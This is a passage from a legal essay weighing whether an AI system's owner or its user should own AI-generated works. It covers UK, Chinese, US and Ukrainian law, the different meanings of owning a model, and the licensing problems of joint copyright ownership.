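Defenders of the AI-owner rule could reply that they need accession only to choose the owner, and that other reasons, such as the need to encourage investment, can justify having the right. This is the most defensible version of the argument, but it is much weaker, because accession no longer establishes that the AI owner already has a right. It only offers a familiar way to allocate a right that the law created for other reasons, and those reasons may favour somebody else.

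### An argument for legislatures

A legislature could still adopt the pattern. The UK judges were interpreting a statute, and Lord Kitchin emphasised that the appeal did not concern whether AI-made inventions should be patentable. He treated that as a policy question about encouraging innovation and granting a monopoly in return for disclosing new technical advances. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing had said that if machine-made inventions are to receive patents, "the 1977 Act will have to be amended". HSF Kramer reports that Thaler and the patent office agreed in 2020 that the patent system needed work to deal with such inventions.

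For UK patents, Parliament would have to allow a patent without a human inventor and name the machine's owner as the person entitled to it. There is some precedent for the second change, since the Patents Act already gives employers certain inventions made by their employees, without relying on an analogy with fruit. But an employer's claim requires a human inventor, so naming machine owners as entitled would not be enough without the first change.

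Copyright would need a smaller change. The existing provision on computer-generated works already requires no human author, so Parliament could replace the person who made the necessary arrangements with the owner of the system.

Abbott argues that giving an AI system's output to the system's owner is consistent with how we treat other machines. The owner of a machine can already use it, rent it out or sell it, and normally owns the goods it makes from the owner's materials. It would be odd if a company used its own inventive machine on its own problems and a stranger owned the results. A rule that follows these expectations would be easy to understand.

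But that example does not distinguish the AI-owner rule from a rule favouring users, because the company is both owner and user. The two rules give different results when the owner lets someone else use the machine, and in that situation property owners ordinarily let the user keep what is produced. Someone who rents an orchard for the season normally keeps the apples, since the apples are what the rent is for. A company that hires out cameras does not expect to own the photographs. If an AI developer is paid for access in the same way, treating AI like other machines suggests that the customer should own the output, and Abbott has to rely on his separate claim that owners would otherwise be less willing to give people access.

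## Legal certainty: why asking who contributed most is hard to answer

Property analogies do not settle whether an AI system's owner or its user should own its output, so the case for the AI-owner rule relies on the practical claim that it is easier to find out who owns a system than who contributed most to its output. Courts in Britain and China have already had to trace people's contributions to computer-produced material. Their decisions support much of this claim, but they also show that the harder question is often whether copyright exists at all, which choosing a different owner does not answer.

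### The "arrangements necessary" test

The best-known contribution test is section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work "in circumstances such that there is no human author", the section treats whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister responsible at the time wanted people to be able to invest in AI "with confidence". The government of the day was thinking of things like weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems.

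Section 9(3) was easy to apply to a weather service that ran its own program on its own data, because the service made every arrangement itself. The wording gives little help when several people are involved. Someone can arrange for a song by setting up and paying for the project, as a producer does, or by making the decisions that shape how it sounds. The section does not rank one kind of arrangement above the other.

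The provision also conflicts with the modern test of originality. It applies only to original works, and since 1988 British courts have adopted the EU standard. Under that standard, a work is original if it is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects the author's creative choices and "personal touch". The Court of Appeal applied it in *THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2023). A work with no human author can hardly carry anyone's personal touch, so some people doubt that section 9(3) can ever apply. The UK government proposes to repeal the section, but thinks a court would probably find a way to give it effect because Parliament clearly intended that. The government concedes that, without case law, it is unclear what an original work made entirely by a machine would be.

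Matulionyte and Lee found only one British judgment that applied section 9(3), *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), and it did not involve AI. Nova made a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money. The program assembled each screen from stored images as the player aimed the cue with a knob and set the strength of the shot with a button. Mr Justice Kitchin had to consider who the author of those screens was if a computer had generated them.

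He chose the programmer, a Mr Jones, who had devised the appearance of the game's elements and the rules that generated each frame, and had written the program. The player had contributed "no skill or labour of an artistic kind" and had merely played the game. The answer was fairly easy because Jones had made the creative decisions as well as writing the software, and the player was not trying to make a picture. No player was claiming the screens either, since Nova's dispute was with rival game makers.

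### Three Chinese answers

Chinese copyright law has no equivalent of section 9(3), so Chinese courts look for a human contribution that makes the output original. Copyright exists because of that contribution, and whoever made it is normally the first owner.

In *Feilin v. Baidu* (2019), a law firm searched a Wolters Kluwer legal database, which produced a statistical report on court cases in the film industry, and published an article based on the report. China Daily's *Copyright concerning computer-generated content put to test* reports that a version without the firm's byline then appeared on Baidu's publishing platform, and that Baidu argued the software had produced the text and graphs automatically. The Beijing Internet Court partly agreed. As Matulionyte and Lee describe the ruling, the database's developer was not the author of the report because it had not run the search, and the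 law firm was not the author because it had only typed a keyword. The database could not be an author because it was not a person.

The firm still won because its article contained its own original writing. On the report itself, the court found that nobody was the owner under existing law, but it favoured the user as a matter of policy because it thought the report better in private hands than in the public domain.

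Eight months later, in *Tencent v. Yingxun*, a court in Shenzhen found human originality in an article that a machine had written in two minutes. The machine, Dreamwriter, collected and checked market data and wrote a report on the Shanghai stock market. A note at the end of the article said that Dreamwriter had written it automatically. Another company copied the article onto its own website. The court held that Tencent's staff had made the necessary creative choices beforehand, when they selected the types of data, the conditions that would trigger an article, the templates and the language material. Zhang and Li (2026), in *AI-generated Content*, report that the court did not see the delay between those choices and the finished article as a problem. It awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan, including costs.

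The company that won *Tencent* was the one that operated the AI system, although Matulionyte and Lee treat the case as a victory for the software developer. WIPO's *Tencent Company v Yingxun Company* (2023) identifies the developer as Tencent Technology (Beijing). The plaintiff was its affiliate Shenzhen Tencent, whose employees used the software, Dreamwriter, to produce the article. According to Rouse's *Tencent Wins Copyright Infringement Action in relation to AI-Generated Work*, the court regarded the article as a work the plaintiff had made as an organisation, under its own direction. If the Beijing affiliate still owned Dreamwriter, the AI-owner rule would have given it the article, and Shenzhen Tencent would have needed a contract for the right to sue over it.

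The third answer came from the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), the first of these cases to involve a modern image generator. Li had used Stable Diffusion, whose model anyone can download, to make a photographic portrait of a young woman. He posted it online, and Liu used it, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem. Li submitted a video recreating the picture step by step. He had downloaded a ready-made package of the software and two further models that other people had published. He entered a list of features he wanted and a much longer list of things to avoid, most of it copied from an online forum. After the first image, he changed the strength of one of the added models, then changed a number that controls the random starting point, and then added a few words such as "shy" and "cool pose" to the prompt. He published the fourth image.

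The court held that these choices, together with the final selection, made Li the author, although it accepted that the model had "drawn" most of the lines and colours. It also considered the comparison with a client who gives an artist instructions, which the U.S. Copyright Office later used against users. The court reasoned that the client of a human artist is not the author because the artist has a will of their own and makes independent choices, whereas an AI model has no will and is a tool, like a camera. The two authorities reached opposite results from the same comparison because the Copyright Office concentrated on who controls the details of the picture and the Beijing court on who is capable of being an author.

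The court held that the model's designer was not the author because it had not intended to create this picture or determined its content in advance. Its intellectual effort had gone into making the tool. The court also noted that the designer's licence claimed no rights in the output. Li asked for 5,000 yuan and received 500, about $70.

In each of these Chinese cases and in *Nova*, the dispute was with an alleged copier trying to escape liability, not between the developer and the user. The judgments are therefore better evidence of how courts decide whether computer output has copyright than of how they would choose between two parties who both claimed it.

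### Proving the creative choices

The court in *Li v. Liu* called for a case-by-case assessment and did not treat everyone who writes a prompt as an author. This has put a burden on later Chinese claimants. Zhang and Li describe a designer named Feng who had published AI-generated pictures of transparent chairs with wings. A company approached her about working together, and after she refused, it began selling a "Butterfly Chair". Her copyright claim failed in 2025 because she had kept no records of how she made the pictures. When she tried to recreate them for the court, the results differed markedly from the originals.

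A creator named Zhou had the same difficulty with a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. According to the National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025), Zhou tried to recreate the image during the lawsuit by having the software describe the finished picture. The court rejected this "after-the-fact simulation" because it did not reproduce the original prompts, and an appeal court upheld the decision. One of the judges advised creators to keep their prompts, drafts and records of what they selected and changed.

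Li may have been fortunate in his software, which let him fix the random starting point so that the same prompts and settings would produce the same image months later. Someone who made equally careful choices in a program without that control, and who saved nothing, would probably lose. The outcome can therefore depend as much on which evidence survives as on what the person contributed.

Other claimants have succeeded. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, calls a ruling from the city of Changshu the second in China to protect an AI-generated image. According to the UK government's account, the creator had edited the image afterwards with ordinary software. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* describes a criminal case in Guangzhou in which two people received suspended prison sentences for copying and reselling more than 1,700 short dramas made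 with AI tools. The court found the dramas original because their creators had supplied scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts.

A Shanghai court took a narrower view of prompts in November 2025. The claimant sought copyright in several sets of prompts they had written, including a request for an illustration in the Art Nouveau style. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Intellectual Property 2026*, the court held that unstructured lists of prompts were only ideas. The decision does not contradict *Li v. Liu*, which concerned copyright in a picture, but the two are in tension. The prompts in that case were also a list, and the court counted them among the choices that made the picture original.

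China's Supreme People's Court has not resolved any of this. Miller (2026) reports in *China Advances Legal Framework for AI Content and Data Ownership* that the court's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs judges to consider how much the user contributed. But Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court's national guidance of 7 September 2026 left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright, because of serious disagreement during drafting. A few days earlier, MLex's *Chinese court sets layered originality test for AI copyright protection* (2026) had reported another structured test from a lower court.

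### Six hundred prompts in Colorado

The American counterpart is *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in which Jason Allen wants the Copyright Office to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains that he refined the image through more than 600 prompts and won first place with it at the Colorado State Fair. Allen compares the AI system to a camera and relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the Copyright Office replied in a January 2026 filing that Allen is claiming creative expression that the AI system Midjourney produced.

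The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as still pending on 28 May. Allen, the user, will own the copyright if he wins, and nobody will if he loses. The company behind Midjourney is not a party and gains nothing from either outcome, except that a win for Allen might make its software more attractive.

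### Why machine learning makes the inquiry harder

Jones wrote the rules of his pool game, so anyone who studied the program could have worked out which screen would follow from a particular turn of the knob. Instead of writing rules for songs, the developer of a music model designs a network and collects recordings, and training adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the model's output resembles those recordings. Matulionyte and Lee point out that this gives developers far less control over the result than traditional programmers had, and that they sometimes cannot predict or explain what their own systems produce. The reason for choosing the programmer in *Nova* therefore applies weakly to machine learning.

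The user's claim does not become stronger because the developer's is weaker. Like the developer, the composer who prompted the system could not foresee the song, and learned what a prompt would do only by trying it. If neither of them determined the melody, a court would be comparing two weak claims and could reasonably decide that nobody made the necessary creative choices.

The suppliers of training data and the people who trained the model also contributed to the song. Asking whose contribution was necessary does not separate the contributors, because the song needed all of them. Asking whose contribution was greatest requires a common measure, and it is hard to compare recordings in a training set with an afternoon of prompting.

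Stable Diffusion's developers, the person who assembled the software package, the makers of the two added models and whoever wrote the prompts on the forum all contributed to Li's portrait. The court discussed only Li and a single "designer". Li had set the strength of one of the added models to 0.75, and if that model's maker had also claimed the portrait, the judges would have had to decide what this setting implied about who contributed most.

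A court also cannot decide once, for all users, who contributed most. Matulionyte and Lee note that some users contribute a great deal to the output and others almost nothing. The same subscriber may contribute a great deal to one work and almost nothing to another on the same day.

### The studio's song under each approach

The reasoning in these cases leads to different owners for the studio's song. Under *Nova*, the best candidate is the person who devised the rules that generate the output, which suggests the developer, or perhaps the consultant for whatever the fine-tuning added. But a judge could equally stress that the player lost because the player was not trying to make something artistic, and favour the composer, who was.

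*Tencent* supports treating the song as the work of the studio as an organisation, because the studio chose the catalogue for fine-tuning and directed both the consultant and the composer. Under *Li v. Liu* the author is the composer, provided that the composer refined the prompts and did not just keep generating songs until a good one came out. But if the composer worked under the studio's direction and the studio was responsible for the song, Chinese law may treat the studio as the author. Under *Feilin* a court could decide that the prompts were no more expressive than search terms and that the song therefore has no author. Nobody owns the song either if the composer, like Feng and Zhou, saved no records, or if the Copyright Office is right about American law.

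Some of this variation only reflects differences between countries, which a well-advised company can look up. But the Chinese courts were all applying the same copyright law, and under their decisions the owner could be the studio, the composer or nobody. The answer may depend on files that the composer deleted before there was any dispute over the song.

### One fact known in advance

Matulionyte and Lee would replace all this with a single rule, "if you own the AI, you own its AI-generated outputs". The studio would know who would own its songs before the composer wrote a prompt, so it could ask the developer for different terms or choose another supplier. Nobody would need to keep drafts to prove ownership, and a court hearing a copying case would not have to reconstruct how the song was made.

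The small sums in the Chinese cases support this argument. Li's hearing included a video and an inspection of settings, and it ended in an award of 500 yuan. Liu submitted evidence that sellers were offering sets of AI images online for as little as 3 yuan. When a right is worth so little, even a brief inquiry into who deserves it can cost more than the right is worth.

But the AI-owner rule would not have helped Feng or Zhou. They lost because they could not show that their pictures had copyright, and the owner of the AI system would have had to prove the same creative choices with less access to the evidence. The rule removes the inquiry only where copyright exists without human creativity, as section 9(3) appears to allow. Elsewhere, a legislature would first have to change the conditions for copyright, and most of the gain in certainty would come from that change.

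Even under section 9(3), a court would have to examine the composer's contribution to decide whether the AI-owner rule applied, because the provision applies only if there is no human author. If the composer's choices were creative enough to make the composer an author, the song is an AI-assisted work and the composer owns it under ordinary copyright law.

Supporters could avoid this by extending the rule to everything an AI system produces. Matulionyte and Lee write that AI owners would own the outputs "regardless of the contributions of the users", though their article is about AI-generated works and presumably does not mean to include AI-assisted ones. Such a rule would be very clear, but if a photographer retouched a picture with an AI tool, the software company that owns the tool would own the picture.

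### Whether the courts are settling on the user

Matulionyte and Lee wrote in 2022, when the reported cases had variously favoured a programmer, a company that both configured and operated its system, and no one at all. Later cases have been more consistent. In *Li v. Liu* and the Changshu and Guangzhou cases, protection went to the people who had used the AI. None of these courts gave a generative model's output to a developer that had merely supplied the model. The UK government now takes the same view of section 9(3), stating that where a general-purpose AI responds to a prompt, the author "will usually be the person who inputted the prompt".

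That statement is not a court ruling, and "usually" leaves room for argument about automated systems or studios where several people work. The Chinese rulings come from lower courts that do not bind one another. Still, if the trend continues, lawyers will be able to say that an AI output belongs to the user or to nobody. The remaining doubt will mostly be about whether the user did enough, and the AI-owner rule does not address that doubt without a change in what copyright protects.

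A rule that the user always owns the output would be as simple to state as the AI-owner rule, but it would also have some difficult cases. Dreamwriter produced articles when set conditions occurred, without a prompt for each one. If an app adds its own instructions to a customer's request and sends both to a model, the user could be the app's operator or the customer. The composer and the studio would also need a rule to decide which of them owns the output, though employment law already supplies one for staff.

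The AI-owner rule has comparable difficulties, beginning with who counts as the owner of a system that one company built and another customised. So neither rule depends on a single fact. But the user rule is easier for outsiders to apply. A film company that wants to license the song will normally hear of it from the studio that released it. Under the AI-owner rule, the company would have to find out which system produced the song and who owned that system at the time, and it is unlikely to learn either from the recording.

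### Predictability and accuracy

A clear rule can consistently give ownership to the wrong person, and who that is depends on the purpose of the right. If the purpose is to reward investment in AI systems, the owner of the system is a plausible choice. If it is to get works into use, the *Feilin* court had good reason to prefer the person with plans for them. A rule giving every song to the party whose name comes first alphabetically would be even more certain, so certainty alone cannot justify the choice.

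In the cases above, the AI-owner rule would often have led to a different answer from the court's. It would have given the *Feilin* report to Wolters Kluwer, whose claim the court considered weaker than the law firm's. In *Li v. Liu* it would have given the rights to a developer that claimed none in the output, or left the court to decide which of several models counted as the system. It might have given the *Tencent* article to the affiliate that had not produced it. The results match only in *Nova*, and only if the system's owner is whoever owns the software, not an arcade that bought the machine. Developers also do not always want the rights the rule would give them. OpenAI told the UK government that repealing section 9(3) would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in its models' output.

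A contribution test also leads to mistakes when evidence is missing. Feng and Zhou may well have made real creative choices and lost because they lacked records. A legislature could reduce both kinds of error by presuming that the user owns the output unless somebody proves otherwise. The studio could then rely on its ownership in ordinary dealings, while the consultant or the developer could still prove a better claim.

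## What it means to own an AI system

The AI-owner rule provides certainty only to the extent that the meaning of "owner" is clear, and the word can refer to at least three parties. The rights holder has the copyright, patents or trade secrets in the system's code and in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The copy owner owns the copy of the model or the machine that runs it, as a reader owns a paperback but not the copyright in the novel. The controller directs the system and pays to run it, whether or not they own any part of it.

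Thaler filled all three roles for DABUS, but different parties fill them for the studio's song. The developer is both rights holder and copy owner, while the studio pays for the work and its composer decides when and for what purpose to run the model.

### How the rule's supporters use the word

Abbott wrote in 2016 that owning a computer, for his purposes, generally meant owning its software. In a later chapter on British law, he explained that by "computers" and "machines" he meant programs, not physical devices. But in 2016, when he listed the possible owners of a computer's inventions, he defined the computer's owner as "the person who owns the AI as a chattel", which is a movable thing such as a car.

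These definitions identify different people whenever a developer sells copies of a program and keeps the copyright. If a hundred laboratories each buy a copy of an inventive program, each laboratory owns its copy as a chattel, while the developer still owns the copyright. Abbott thought developer ownership would interfere with the sale of computers, which suggests that he would favour the laboratories. His main example, IBM's Watson, does not settle which owner he meant, because IBM offered Watson as a web service and so kept both the rights and the copies.

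His remarks on licensing are also hard to reconcile. He wrote that a developer who licenses an AI remains its owner and the customer is "simply a user". He then imagined a licence under which customers assign any future inventions to the licensor. If the licensor owned the inventions by default, customers would have nothing to assign. The clause may be only a precaution, but it makes more sense if the customer owns what their copy invents.

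Matulionyte and Lee mostly use "owner" to mean the holder of the intellectual property rights in the AI system. They treat selling software as assigning those rights, and observe that the industry seldom does this. Developers normally grant licences instead, so they would usually remain the owners, even when an exclusive licensee controls the system and plans to exploit the results. However, their comparison with the buyer of an orchard is closer to owning a copy of the software, because the buyer has bought a physical thing.

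If developers seldom assign their rights, the AI-owner rule will usually produce the same result as a rule that the developer owns the output. Matulionyte and Lee criticise the developer rule in the first half of their article, and their own rule avoids those criticisms only when the developer has transferred ownership of the model.

### Who the owner would be in practice

The table applies each meaning to arrangements that are already common or easy to foresee, assuming that no contract deals with the output.

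| Arrangement | Rights holder | Copy owner | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sold outright | Buyer if the sale included the rights, otherwise seller | Buyer | Buyer |
| Exclusive licence, with the licensee running the model | Developer, though US copyright law may favour the licensee | Licensee owns the machine; the licence may reserve the copy | Licensee |
| Cloud service | Developer | Developer, or the company whose servers it rents | Customer for each task, developer for the system |
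| Open weights on the user's computer | Developer, if any right exists | User | User |
| Fine-tuned model on the developer's servers | Developer, perhaps with the client or consultant | Developer | Client for each task, developer for the system |
| Agent calling several companies' models | Each company whose model contributed | Each company whose servers ran a model | Whoever set the agent to work |
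| Jointly developed model | The partners together | Whichever partner runs the copy | Whichever partner directs the task |
| Disputed weights | Unknown until the dispute ends | Whoever owns the machine, with the copy in dispute | Whoever is running the model |
| Stolen weights | Original developer | Thief owns the machine but has no right to the copy | Thief |

The question of who owns an AI system has a single answer only when the system is sold outright with its rights. A buyer who receives just a copy may not own even the copy. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a US federal appeals court held that customers who had paid for design software on disc only licensed their copies, because the licence restricted how they could use and transfer them. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice treated a paid download with a permanent licence as a sale of the copy. So a buyer might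 own the copy in Germany but not in California, even if the purchase were the same.

American copyright law treats an exclusive licence as a transfer of ownership of the rights it covers, whereas in Britain the licensor remains the owner. Matulionyte and Lee's assumption that a developer remains the owner after granting an exclusive licence is therefore safer in Britain than in the United States.

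For a cloud service, the rights holder is the easiest of the three to identify. Treating the machine's owner as the system's owner gives a strange result if the developer rents its servers, because the song could then belong to a data-centre company with no connection to the studio.

Who owns a fine-tuned model depends partly on how the consultant did the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can produce a small separate file that adjusts the original model. The studio or the consultant could then hold whatever rights exist in that file, while the developer keeps the rest. Fine-tuning can also change weights throughout the model, leaving no clear line between the developer's weights and the consultant's. If the contracts don't settle ownership, the consultant may have a better claim to the changes than the studio that paid for them, because under American law freelancers normally keep the copyright in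 their work. The studio might then have no share in the customised model, even though it chose the catalogue and commissioned the song.

Li generated his portrait by combining models from three makers. If "owner" means whoever holds the rights in a model, all three makers might have owned the portrait, and Li would not. If it means whoever owns a copy of the model, the portrait was Li's. The Beijing court reached that same result by examining the choices he made.

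An agent can leave a work with several owners without the user noticing. The composer might ask an assistant for a finished track, and the assistant might send the lyrics to one company's model, the melody to a second's and the mixing to a third's. Matulionyte and Lee accept that modules with different owners could lead to shared ownership between strangers, but they doubt this will happen often and suggest that contracts might deal with it. Proving who owns the track would also require a log of which model did what, and a composer who did not save drafts may not have saved the log either.

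The partners in a jointly developed model can negotiate with each other, but a user who wants permission to release a song still has to find out who the partners are and which of them can grant it.

In a footnote, Matulionyte and Lee exclude disputes over who owns the AI from the scope of their article. Their examples are systems built outside an employment relationship and systems trained on improperly acquired data. These disputes matter more under their rule than under a test based on the composer's contribution. If two former business partners both claim a music model, their rule puts every song the model has made in dispute, including customers' songs. Under a contribution test, the partners could fight over the model without affecting the songs.

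If someone steals a model's weights, a rights-holder rule would give the original developer whatever the thief produces with them, much as the owner of a stolen cow generally owns its calf. A rule based on control alone would give those works to the thief unless the legislature required the control to be lawful. But under the rights-holder rule, an innocent customer of the thief's website would lose their songs to a developer they had never dealt with.

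### Whether anyone owns the weights

Defining the owner of an AI system as the person who holds the rights in it assumes that such rights exist. Copyright protects the code that people write to train and run a model. But anyone can freely download much of that code, and it does little without the weights, which account for most of the developer's investment. Copyright protection for the weights is doubtful.

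The argument for copyright in a model is that engineers choose its design, training data and settings. The Shenzhen court gave Tencent's staff credit for choices of roughly this kind. The argument against is that a program calculates the billions of numbers in a large model, and nobody chooses any particular one. The U.S. Copyright Office refuses to protect prompted images because, in its view, the user has too little control over the result, and an engineer has no more control over an individual weight. The cost of training does not support a claim in the United States, where *Feist* ruled out copyright based on effort alone. A country that denies copyright to AI output because no human made it may therefore have to deny copyright to the model for the same reason.

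Europe has a separate right that rewards substantial investment in databases. It covers collections of independent items that a person can consult individually. The right fits AI models badly because a single model weight means nothing by itself.

British law might protect weights as a computer-generated work under section 9(3), if that section survives. The author would then be whoever made the arrangements necessary for the training. That person is usually easy to identify when one company trained the model, but the test is still a contribution test. A British court would have to apply it to the model to find the AI's owner, before the AI-owner rule could spare the court from applying it to the song.

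Trade secret law is the strongest protection for a model whose developer keeps the weights private, but several companies could qualify as the owner or holder of the same model. The American federal statute counts someone who holds a licence to a trade secret as an owner, and the EU's directive defines the holder as whoever lawfully controls the secret.

Publishing a model's weights ends their trade secret protection. If copyright does not cover the weights either, an open model may have no rights holder, although its developer can still enforce licence terms against people who accepted them. Abbott's exception for AI systems without an owner would then apply to many widely used models, but it does not settle who gets their output.

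The AI-owner rule could also apply to the model itself. Suppose the studio uses an AI agent, built on another company's model, to train a new music model with little human direction. The new model's weights are AI-generated output, so by default the rule would give any right in them to the company that owns the agent's model. That company would then own the studio's music model and, through it, the songs.

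### Microsoft and OpenAI

Large companies already divide the rights in a model between them. OpenAI develops the GPT models, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and its main cloud provider. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will normally appear first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, but OpenAI may now also offer them through any other provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share.

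Suppose the studio uses an OpenAI model through Azure. If "owner" means rights holder, the owner is probably OpenAI, because Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive and does not transfer ownership. Before April, that licence was at least partly exclusive, so American copyright law might have treated Microsoft as the owner of some of the rights. Trade secret law might still treat both companies as owners. The studio would have to work this out from a contract between two other companies, and the terms of that contract changed while the service stayed much the same.

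If "owner" means the owner of the copy, the owner is probably Microsoft, whose machines run the model. If the same prompt were sent to the same model through a rival cloud, the resulting song would belong to the rival. Nobody has a good reason to want that result, but it follows from taking the comparison with machines and orchards literally.

The arrangement also bears on the idea that ownership should follow investment. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, but a shareholder does not own a company's property, so holding shares would not by itself make Microsoft the owner of OpenAI's models or their output. Microsoft gets its return from the shares, the revenue payments and the licence, none of which requires anyone to own what customers make with the models.

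### Requiring control as well as ownership

One way to narrow the rule is to require the AI owner to control the system too, an idea that Matulionyte and Lee take from the 2020 DABUS judgment. They suggest that the judge may have been thinking of systems that an owner has licensed to someone else. They reject requiring both legal and factual control because, if one company owns a system and a licensee controls it, neither meets both conditions and the output would fall into the public domain.

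They are right about that consequence. In most of the arrangements in the table, one party owns the system and another controls it, so the combined test would protect little except the output of companies that run their own models on their own work. A legislature that wanted a narrow right might choose the test for that reason.

However, Matulionyte and Lee's objection applies only to a test that requires both conditions. A rule based on control alone would give the output to the licensee. They do not discuss this option, although it avoids the gap they cite in rejecting control. It would also let the media company in their example own its articles.

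Control has a different weakness, which is that several parties can each have some of it. The developer of a cloud service decides what the model will refuse and when to update it, and can switch it off, while the customer decides what to request and which outputs to keep. British courts have had a similar difficulty identifying a film's producer, defined as the person who makes the necessary arrangements. Abbott notes that the courts have considered who started the project, who paid for it and whether the film would have existed without a particular person's input. A loosely worded control test would probably lead judges to the same questions, and so back to a contribution test.

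A legislature could make the test stricter by defining the controller as the person or company on whose account the system ran. Billing records would normally identify the studio without anyone examining the composer's prompts. The definition would also work for an agent that runs unattended for months, since somebody set it up and pays for it. It would be hard to apply to free services that require no account, but it would be about as predictable as a test based on who owns the rights in the weights. However, it would favour users, and the AI-owner rule was supposed to replace a rule that did so.

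### Ukraine's special right

Ukraine has tried to define the owner in legislation. The *Law of Ukraine On Copyright and Related Rights*, in force since 1 January 2023, protects "non-original objects generated by a computer program" with a special right separate from copyright. These objects must differ from existing similar ones, and a program must produce them without a person's direct participation. The right arises automatically, gives its holder the same economic rights as copyright and expires 25 years after the end of the year in which the program generated the object. It includes no moral rights, such as the right to be named as author.

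Article 33 gives the right to people who own the economic rights in the program or "have licensing powers" to it. It lists the program's authors, their heirs, anyone who has acquired the authors' economic rights, and the program's lawful users. A contract may provide otherwise. The list includes program owners, as the AI-owner rule would require, but it also includes users, and the article does not rank one above the other.

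Shtefan (2025), in *Sui generis protection of AI-generated outputs in Ukraine*, counts this flexibility as an advantage. A contract can give the right to the developer and license the user, give it to the user and let the developer use the output for purposes such as advertising, or name both as holders. According to the IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024), however, Article 33 is "extremely problematic", partly because it does not clearly define who holds the right. That criticism is more persuasive, because a default rule matters mainly to parties without a suitable contract, and Article 33 does not settle the question for them.

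A lawful user is defined as someone who "lawfully owns a copy" of a lawfully made program. Read literally, this includes a person who runs a downloaded model but excludes the customer of a cloud service, who has no copy. Only the developer could then claim songs made through its website, while both the developer and the user could claim songs made with a downloaded model. Shtefan reads the category more broadly, as covering people who use an AI system under a licence agreement, which would include cloud customers.

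It is also uncertain which rights in a model would entitle someone to the special right. The statute defines a computer program as a set of instructions, in words, numbers or any other form, that makes a computer achieve a result. Weights are numbers, but they are arguably data that the instructions use. Shtefan treats generative AI as a computer program. If a court decided that the weights were not part of a program, the special right might go to whoever wrote the software that runs the model, which might not be the company that trained it.

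The holder must also have respected the rights in any protected works "used in the process of generating" the output. The IPKat takes this to include training data and doubts that users could show compliance. A developer at least knows what it trained on, so the condition may favour developers in practice even though the list treats users and developers equally.

The right has hardly been tested. In September 2024 Ukraine's intellectual property office announced that it had registered three books containing AI-generated pictures, including *Easter cards*, a collection whose editor registered her rights in it. The office did not apply Article 33 to these books, because the registration procedure covers copyright and not the special right. Shtefan reported in 2025 that nobody had yet applied the special right, and Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*,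 report no landmark copyright decisions on AI in Ukraine. No court has therefore had to choose between a program's owner and its user.

Shtefan suggests replacing automatic protection with registration, which would last five years and be renewable for another five. She argues that developers and users may not want the right, since owning an output could also make them liable if it infringes someone else's work. Registration would also help anyone trying to license a song, because there would be a named holder to contact.

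## Shared ownership and the cost of getting permission

Naming a copyright holder makes a song easier to license only if that holder's permission is enough. If several people own the copyright, a film company that wants the song may have to find and persuade all of them. Matulionyte and Lee expect the AI-owner rule to make shared ownership rarer than a contribution test would, and easier to manage where it remains.

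### How a developer and a user could share a song

More than one person can qualify under a contribution test. Suppose a British court decides that the studio's song needed both the developer's work on the model and the composer's prompting. If the court does not rank one of these arrangements above the other, the developer and the composer may own the copyright together. Even a small contribution can lead to a large share. CopyrightUser's *The Two Heads*, a guide to British copyright law, describes the *Beckingham* case, in which a session musician received an equal share in a song although his contribution was mainly a new fourteen-note introduction.

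People who contribute separately to the same work are not usually joint authors. Under British law, they must have collaborated, and their contributions must not be distinct. American law requires them to have intended their contributions to merge into one work. A developer that never hears of a song made with its AI system will struggle to meet either condition.

In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Ginsburg and Budiardjo examine this problem in American law. They compare the user of a generative system to the reader of a "Choose your own adventure" book, who picks among the options but cannot change what the writer has already put there, whereas collaborators alter their own work in response to each other. Ginsburg and Budiardjo also imagine a newspaper that pays a technology company to build a machine for turning agency reports into articles in the newspaper's style. Unless the programmers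 and the editors work together on a particular article, it has no author, because the programmers could not foresee its content and the editors did not control how the machine wrote it.

Matulionyte and Lee cite this article for the possibility that a developer and a user could be co-owners. The article allows this only where the two really collaborate, and says that sending prompts back and forth probably doesn't count. In the United States, the AI-owner rule would therefore mostly prevent a kind of shared ownership that seldom arises. This argument for the rule is stronger in a country that protects AI-generated works and divides the right among contributors, the sort of law Matulionyte and Lee have in mind.

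### What joint owners can do without each other

British law in effect lets joint owners of a copyright act only if they all agree. According to CopyrightUser, an owner who tries to license the work alone infringes the others' copyright.

American law is less strict. In *Davis v. Blige* (2007), a federal appeals court explained that each co-owner may use the work and grant non-exclusive licences, which leave the owners free to license other people too. A co-owner who earns money from such a licence must share it with the others. An exclusive licence needs every co-owner's consent.

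*Fractional Ownership and Copyright Licensing* (Caoui and Galasso, 2024) reports that, in practice, film producers negotiate with every music publisher that owns part of a song, even though American law would often let them deal with only one. They do this because they want to show their films abroad, and most other countries require all the owners to agree. American courts also disagree about some licences that a single owner grants. Universal owns 90% of the composition copyright in Coldplay's "A Sky Full of Stars" and EMI owns 10%, so under this practice a producer needs EMI's agreement as much as Universal's.

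### The anticommons

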